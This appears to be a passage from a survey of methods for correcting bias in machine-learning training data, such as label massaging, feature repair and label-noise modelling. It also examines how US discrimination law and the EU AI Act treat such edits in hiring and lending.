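Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, ran a more controlled experiment. They started with student records in which boys and girls had similar results, treated those results as fair, and then added bias themselves. To create label bias, they lowered the disadvantaged group's scores and added random noise before deciding who passed. A bias setting of 0.3 takes three points off every disadvantaged student's grade, on a scale from 0 to 20. In other versions they removed records,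 for example by dropping more of the disadvantaged group's low scorers.

Researchers tested eight methods, including massaging and reweighting, at up to ten levels of bias. When they scored the models on the original data, the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappeared. Which methods worked best depended on how the bias had entered the data.

Their results also show which measurements an organisation can trust. Label bias distorted measured accuracy and equalised odds, but not the gap in favourable predictions between groups, because measuring that gap doesn't require labels. Missing records distorted all three measures. A bank with biased labels but complete records can therefore measure how far its decisions are from demographic parity, but not their real accuracy.

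The four versions of the data had between 532 and 7,632 students. The groups were nearly equal by design, so the experiment is a poor guide to cases where the groups really differ.

### Telling the model how the labels went wrong

The method in *ProbLog4Fairness* leaves the recorded labels unchanged. Like the method of Kehrenberg and colleagues, it converts each prediction of the true label into a prediction of the recorded label during training. But the probabilities it uses for this conversion describe how the labeling errors arose, rather than coming from a target rate. In the student data, for example, a boy who passed had a 70 percent chance of being labeled as passing, and a girl who passed had an 85 percent chance.

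Tested against the students' real results, this method predicted better than massaging, than a model that ignored sex, and than a method that adjusts decisions after training. The gap between boys and girls in its predictions was also close to the small real gap. Testing against the biased labels made the other methods wrongly appear better.

The comparison was uneven, though, because the researchers calculated the bias probabilities from the real exam results, which were not available to massaging. The experiment therefore shows the value of knowing the bias at least as much as the merit of one algorithm. The researchers calculate that estimating one such probability to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, requires 184 people from the disadvantaged group whose true outcome is known to be favourable, a sample that many employers could collect.

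Describing the bias in more detail did not always improve predictions. A simpler version, which assumed that nobody who failed had received a passing label, predicted better than the full one. Only 67 girls and 82 boys had failed, so the full version may have relied on poor estimates.

The researchers also created artificial data in which the groups really differed and the labels were biased as well. Their method kept the real difference and removed the difference that the bias had added. The other fairness methods, including massaging, pushed the total difference towards zero.

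A further test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling". Other researchers had corrected the labels for whether a person's mouth is slightly open. When tested against the corrected labels, a model trained on them had an F1 score 10.18 percent higher than one trained on the original labels. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the model identifies.

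*ProbLog4Fairness* recovered part of that improvement from the original labels. It did better when it allowed for errors linked to smiling, blurred images and high cheekbones together than when it allowed for only one of these. As with the students' study time, label errors can be linked to several characteristics at once. The CelebA experiment tests label correction more than fairness, because none of these characteristics defines a legally protected group. Neither this experiment nor the one with students included feature repair.

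### Editing both sides for one task

The method in *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (Sohn, Lin and Song, 2026) takes each person's features, group and outcome, and edits the features and the outcome together. An organisation could then give the edited data to others, who would train their own models on it.

They argue that making the features themselves independent of the group, as feature repair tries to do, is stricter than necessary. Their measure of dependence, ρ, is the highest correlation that any function of the features can have with any function of the group. It is 0 when the two are independent. For any prediction u(X̃) calculated from the edited features,

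ρ(u(X̃), A) ≤ ρ(X̃, A).

A model computes its prediction from the features, so the prediction can be independent of the group even when the features are not. Suppose an employer's data include hair length, which reveals sex but doesn't help predict performance. If a method can change each record only by a limited amount, editing hair length wastes some of that allowance. Sohn and colleagues penalise only the dependence between the model's predictions and the group.

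In a small demonstration, three kinds of model trained on the edited data all balanced accuracy and fairness better than models trained on data from earlier methods that equalise the groups' data directly. The paper measures error against the original outcome rather than the edited one, which makes the comparison more convincing. It also reports better results than recent competing methods on tabular and image data.

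If the original outcome is biased, however, a low error against it doesn't show that the method has recovered the truth. Data tailored to one task may also be harder to reuse for other tasks than the representations of Zemel and colleagues.

### Testing the incentive directly

All these experiments measure a model's accuracy or fairness after an edit, but not how much the edit changes the reward for better information, which is the subject of the incentive argument. A model can be reasonably accurate even if a new, informative feature would do little to improve its fit to the training labels.

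A researcher could test this directly on the student data by training two models without study time as a feature, one on massaged labels and the other on repaired features with the biased labels. The researcher would then add study time, retrain both models, and compare how much each one's training loss fell with how much its predictions of real exam results improved. If study time lowered a model's training loss but made those predictions worse, training would be rewarding the model for reproducing the participants' stereotype.

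## How discrimination law treats edited labels and edited features

US discrimination law has two main doctrines, and editing data to satisfy one can breach the other. **Disparate treatment** means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. **Disparate impact** means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without a good enough reason. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that the business needs it. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which stopped a power company from selecting workers by intelligence tests and high school diplomas, both closely correlated with race. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies both doctrines to employment, and regulators have long applied both to lending.

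Accuracy is no defence to disparate treatment. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, describe Supreme Court decisions that stopped pension plans from charging women more or paying them less, even though women live longer on average. A model that must use a student's sex to correct for a biased music test therefore raises a legal problem, however much the information improves its predictions.

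### Are edited labels falsified data?

Jiang and Nachum warn that changing labels or features may have legal consequences because "it is a form of training on falsified data". They cite no statute or court decision for this, but a law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016). According to its abstract, there is often no obvious way to adjust data to remove the effects of past intentional discrimination, and changing the results after the data mining is finished is legally disputed. Neither point is a rule against training on edited labels, so the warning looks more like an inference by Jiang and Nachum than settled law.

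Whether editing labels counts as discrimination seems to depend on why people were treated differently, not on whether the labels are false. If a bank flipped labels at random, its training table would be just as false as a massaged one, but the bank would not have classified anyone by race. Massaging does classify people by race, because it raises labels only for members of one group and lowers them only for members of the other. The falsity would matter more if the bank showed the table to an investor or regulator as its real lending history.

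Jiang and Nachum consider their reweighting method closer to legal standards because it leaves every record unchanged. But the weights depend on group membership, so a court that objected to classifying people by race would have much the same reason to object to the weights.

The warning about falsifying labels can also apply to some methods that leave the training data unchanged. Suppose each wrong prediction adds 1 to the training loss, and the designer subtracts 1.5 for every approval in group b to close the gap in approval rates. For someone in group b who defaulted, approval now gives a loss of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and refusal gives 0. Training therefore favours approval by 0.5, exactly as if someone had changed the label to "repaid" and given the row a weight of 0.5. If only the changed label counted as falsified, the law would treat two programs differently even though they produce the same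 model.

### Adjusting scores by group

Feature repair faces a more specific obstacle in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-off scores, or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban was a response to "race-norming" by the US Employment Service, which had been converting scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery into percentiles within racial groups, so that employers saw how each applicant ranked against others of the same race.

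Rank-based repair works in almost the same way. In an example with invented test scores, Feldman and colleagues show a man and a woman with the same original score receiving very different repaired scores because of their sex. An employer that did this to a hiring test would violate the Act, even if it left the labels unchanged and so preserved the reward for predicting them.

The same provision rules out separate thresholds on employment tests, even though they are the most accurate way to reach parity. It is less clear whether the ban on adjusting results of an "employment related test" covers anything beyond conventional tests, such as a score that software calculates from a CV. Credit scores fall outside the provision, but Ho and Xiang say race-based thresholds for loans would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

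A designer might try to avoid the problem by ranking people within a category other than race. Feldman and colleagues point out that repair can use an attribute that correlates with race, such as high school, as in the Texas admissions rule. Ho and Xiang think such proxies carry less legal risk, but a court may still look at the purpose behind them. The Supreme Court said in 2016 that the Texas plan could not be understood apart from its aim of increasing minority enrolment. But that year a federal appeals court applied a much more lenient test to a contracting programme for "socially disadvantaged" businesses, because the statute did not classify anyone by race.

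### The firefighters' exam

The firefighter data that researchers use to test fairness methods come from promotion exams in New Haven, Connecticut. The results would have led to no Black firefighters being promoted, and the city discarded them because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. The city had acted because of race, without a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable.

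Feldman and colleagues call this "an interesting circularity" that any repair of disparate impact has to address. An organisation repairs its data because the outcomes differ by race, and that reason can make the repair disparate treatment. Repairing the exam scores was a reasonable way to test an algorithm, but using the repaired scores to choose New Haven's lieutenants and captains would have conflicted with the 1991 ban.

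*Ricci* may leave more room for changes made before anyone takes the test. Ho and Xiang note that the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for a particular exam, whereas loan applicants have usually not relied on a particular version of the bank's model. The Court also did not object to the steps the exam's designers took to avoid bias, which included oversampling minority firefighters when they studied what the job involved. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (Salem, Desai and Gupta, 2022) also argues that the decision need not prevent employers from taking bias into account in hiring.

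On this reading, the safest change to a label is probably the kind Obermeyer and colleagues made when they predicted illness instead of medical spending. The new label applies to every patient in the same way, and nobody's record changes because of their race. A health system could make that change while designing the model and justify it on medical grounds. Massaging the spending figures until Black and White patients had equal rates of selection would be much harder to defend.

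### Using group membership only in training

Massaging has one legal advantage over repair, because it uses group membership only to prepare the training data and the finished model doesn't need it.

*Stretching Human Laws* (2022) defends this kind of partial blindness, arguing that an employer can let a system use race during training, but not when it assesses candidates, and still comply with Title VII. The article calls this a "Goldilocks" solution because it falls between ignoring race altogether and using it in every decision.

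Ho and Xiang are more doubtful. Such models can treat people differently by group in practice, as when the model in Lipton and colleagues' experiment favoured candidates with long hair. They can also be both less accurate and less fair than a model that uses the sensitive attribute openly. Government bodies that classify people by race must show that their method is narrowly tailored to their goal, which is hard to do if another model would be fairer at the same accuracy.

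Ho and Xiang illustrate the drawback of blindness with a technology company that predicts job performance from the number of optional computer science courses a candidate took. In their artificial data, this number is almost useless for predicting the performance of minority candidates, who took fewer courses because they felt alienated in those classes. As with the SAT scores, a model that isn't given a candidate's group therefore rejects many people who would do the job well. Editing past hiring labels would not give the final model the group information it lacks.

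### Corrections based on an organisation's own discrimination

Ho and Xiang expect courts to treat most fairness methods as affirmative action, and they look for the branch of constitutional law most likely to allow it. The law on university admissions was a poor fit even in 2020, because an algorithm has to assign a number to every factor it uses. The Supreme Court had struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants 20 extra points out of 150, but had allowed the university's law school to consider race as part of an individual assessment with no fixed points.

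Government contracting offered a better fit. Courts had allowed some programmes that gave minority-owned firms a price advantage, if the government had contributed to the disparity and could measure it. Governments typically measured it by comparing minority-owned firms' share of qualified firms with their share of contracts. A federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department programme because the studies behind it were too weak, but it did not rule that price adjustments were always illegal.

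Ho and Xiang would apply this test to algorithms. An organisation would measure how much its own past discrimination contributed to a disparity and correct the disparity by that amount. For example, if Michigan could show that its preference for the children of alumni had cost minority applicants an average of 20 points, it would have an argument for giving them 20 points back.

Massaging would be hard to justify under this test. Suppose an employer accepted 50 of 100 past applicants in group a and 30 of 100 in group b. Independent assessors re-examine the files and find that the employer wrongly rejected eight people in group b. Ho and Xiang's reasoning supports correcting those eight labels. Massaging bases the number of changes on the gap in acceptance rates, so it would promote ten people in group b and demote ten in group a, without evidence that any of the ten demoted people had been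 wrongly accepted.

Feature repair may be even harder to defend legally than label repair. An employer may be able to show that it caused the errors in its hiring labels, because it made those decisions itself, but differences in applicants' incomes or test scores usually come from schools, other employers and government policy. Ho and Xiang acknowledge that a test based on an organisation's own responsibility would leave many wider injustices uncorrected. They suggest that evidence of past government discrimination, such as federal housing policies that increased segregation, could strengthen the case for government action.

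An organisation can also misread its labels. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a risk assessment that treated men and women separately, because women had lower recorded rates of reoffending and a single model would overestimate their risk. But if courts had been more lenient towards women who did the same things as men, part of that difference would be label bias. A separate model for women would then preserve that leniency, which a single model might partly correct. The size of the adjustment should depend on how much of the difference came from the courts.

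The law has since become less favourable, as Ho and Xiang warned it might. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, but it still recognised an interest in remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. That leaves some support for corrections based on evidence of particular violations, but very little for closing a gap merely because it exists. Private employers face a somewhat different test under Title VII, which has allowed temporary, voluntary plans to correct a clear workforce imbalance if the plans don't unnecessarily harm other employees.

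### Testing prices instead of policing inputs

Under lending law, regulators have traditionally asked what information a lender used. A machine learning model can infer most forbidden information from the rest of an application, so Gillis (2022) argues in *The Input Fallacy* that regulators should instead test the prices the model produces.

Gillis simulated a lender using mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. The lender trained a model on 2,000 borrowers, with more than 40 variables for each, and applied it to 2,000 others. Even with the age column removed, a model could use the same data to predict whether someone was older than the local median age. Given one borrower above that median and one below, it would rank them correctly about 84 percent of the time. For marital status, the figure was 90 percent.

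Removing obvious proxies didn't solve the problem either. When Gillis deleted race and the ten variables most strongly correlated with it, the gap in median predicted risk between white and minority borrowers shrank but remained. Limiting the model to a short list of traditional lending variables made it less accurate. This limit could also shut out people who have no formal credit history but whose other records show they pay their bills.

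A separate simulation showed that hiding race can widen the gap between groups, much as withholding sex did in the music example. In the simulation, the lender sees only whether someone went to college, and discrimination in admissions has kept some able minority students out. Adding race to the model brings the two groups' predicted risks closer together.

The mortgage data did not include whether people repaid, so Gillis simulated the defaults. She started from a model of which applications lenders had rejected, then adjusted the rates to match published default figures. The simulated labels may therefore contain the prejudices of the loan officers who made those decisions. This hardly affects the finding that age and marital status can be predicted from the data, but it makes the racial gap in predicted risk poor evidence about real borrowers.

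Gillis proposes a test in three steps:

1. The lender chooses its inputs and algorithm and produces a pricing rule.
2. The regulator applies the rule to a fixed set of hypothetical borrowers.
3. The regulator checks whether similar borrowers get similar prices, and whether the gaps between groups are larger or smaller than under an alternative such as the lender's previous method.

A regulator could do this before the lender offered anyone a loan, but would still have to decide which borrowers count as similar and how large a gap is too large. Gillis leaves both questions open.

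Gillis sets aside methods that edit training data, arguing that they often don't state their goal and don't deal with real differences between groups when the model is applied to new applicants. The first criticism is unfair to massaging and repair, which both aim explicitly at parity. The second applies well to massaging, which can equalise the labels and still leave a gap in the decisions, but less well to repair, which also edits new applicants' features.

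A regulator that tested the prices borrowers are charged would detect a label edit that made the training data look fairer but didn't help borrowers. But if the test measured only gaps between groups, a bank could pass by labelling everyone a repayer and charging them all the same price. To preserve the incentive to predict accurately, the regulator would also need to compare predicted risks with recorded repayments.

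### The US government's retreat from disparate impact

Gillis's proposal builds on disparate impact, which the federal government has since tried to stop enforcing. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review the rules supporting them. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a lending rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal funding. In employment, the government retreated further from disparate impact with the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the removal of the 1978 hiring guidelines.

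Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, in the same Act that banned score adjustments, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Workers can therefore still sue over hiring rules that have an unjustified disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

The ban on disparate treatment remains fully in force. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that majority-group plaintiffs don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than other plaintiffs under Title VII. An employer that edits its data by group may therefore face a greater risk of federal action than one that leaves a large gap between groups in place. Employers now have more legal reason to look for changes that apply to everyone in the same way, such as a better-measured label or a more relevant test.

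### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European law puts more weight on finding and correcting bias. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes most systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to check training data for bias and take steps to reduce it. The data must also be, as far as possible, "free of errors" for their intended purpose. This requirement is closer to a rule about falsified data than anything Jiang and Nachum cite. It gives developers a reason to correct labels they can show are wrong, but makes it harder to justify recording repayments that never happened.

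Developers need to know people's ethnicity to measure a gap between ethnic groups, but EU data protection law normally restricts the use of that data. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion and health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, not share it with other organisations, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends. Sex and age are not in these sensitive categories, so developers can use them under the ordinary data protection rules.

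These conditions suit some methods better than others. A developer could use ethnicity data to audit past labels, correct the errors, train a model and then delete the data. Rank-based repair needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the model is in use, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete. Permission to process the data for correcting bias also does not make it lawful to treat applicants differently by ethnicity.

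Under the 2024 Act, these requirements would begin to apply to recruitment and credit systems on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so lenders may not have to comply by the original date. The Commission also proposed extending the permission to use sensitive data to other kinds of AI system.
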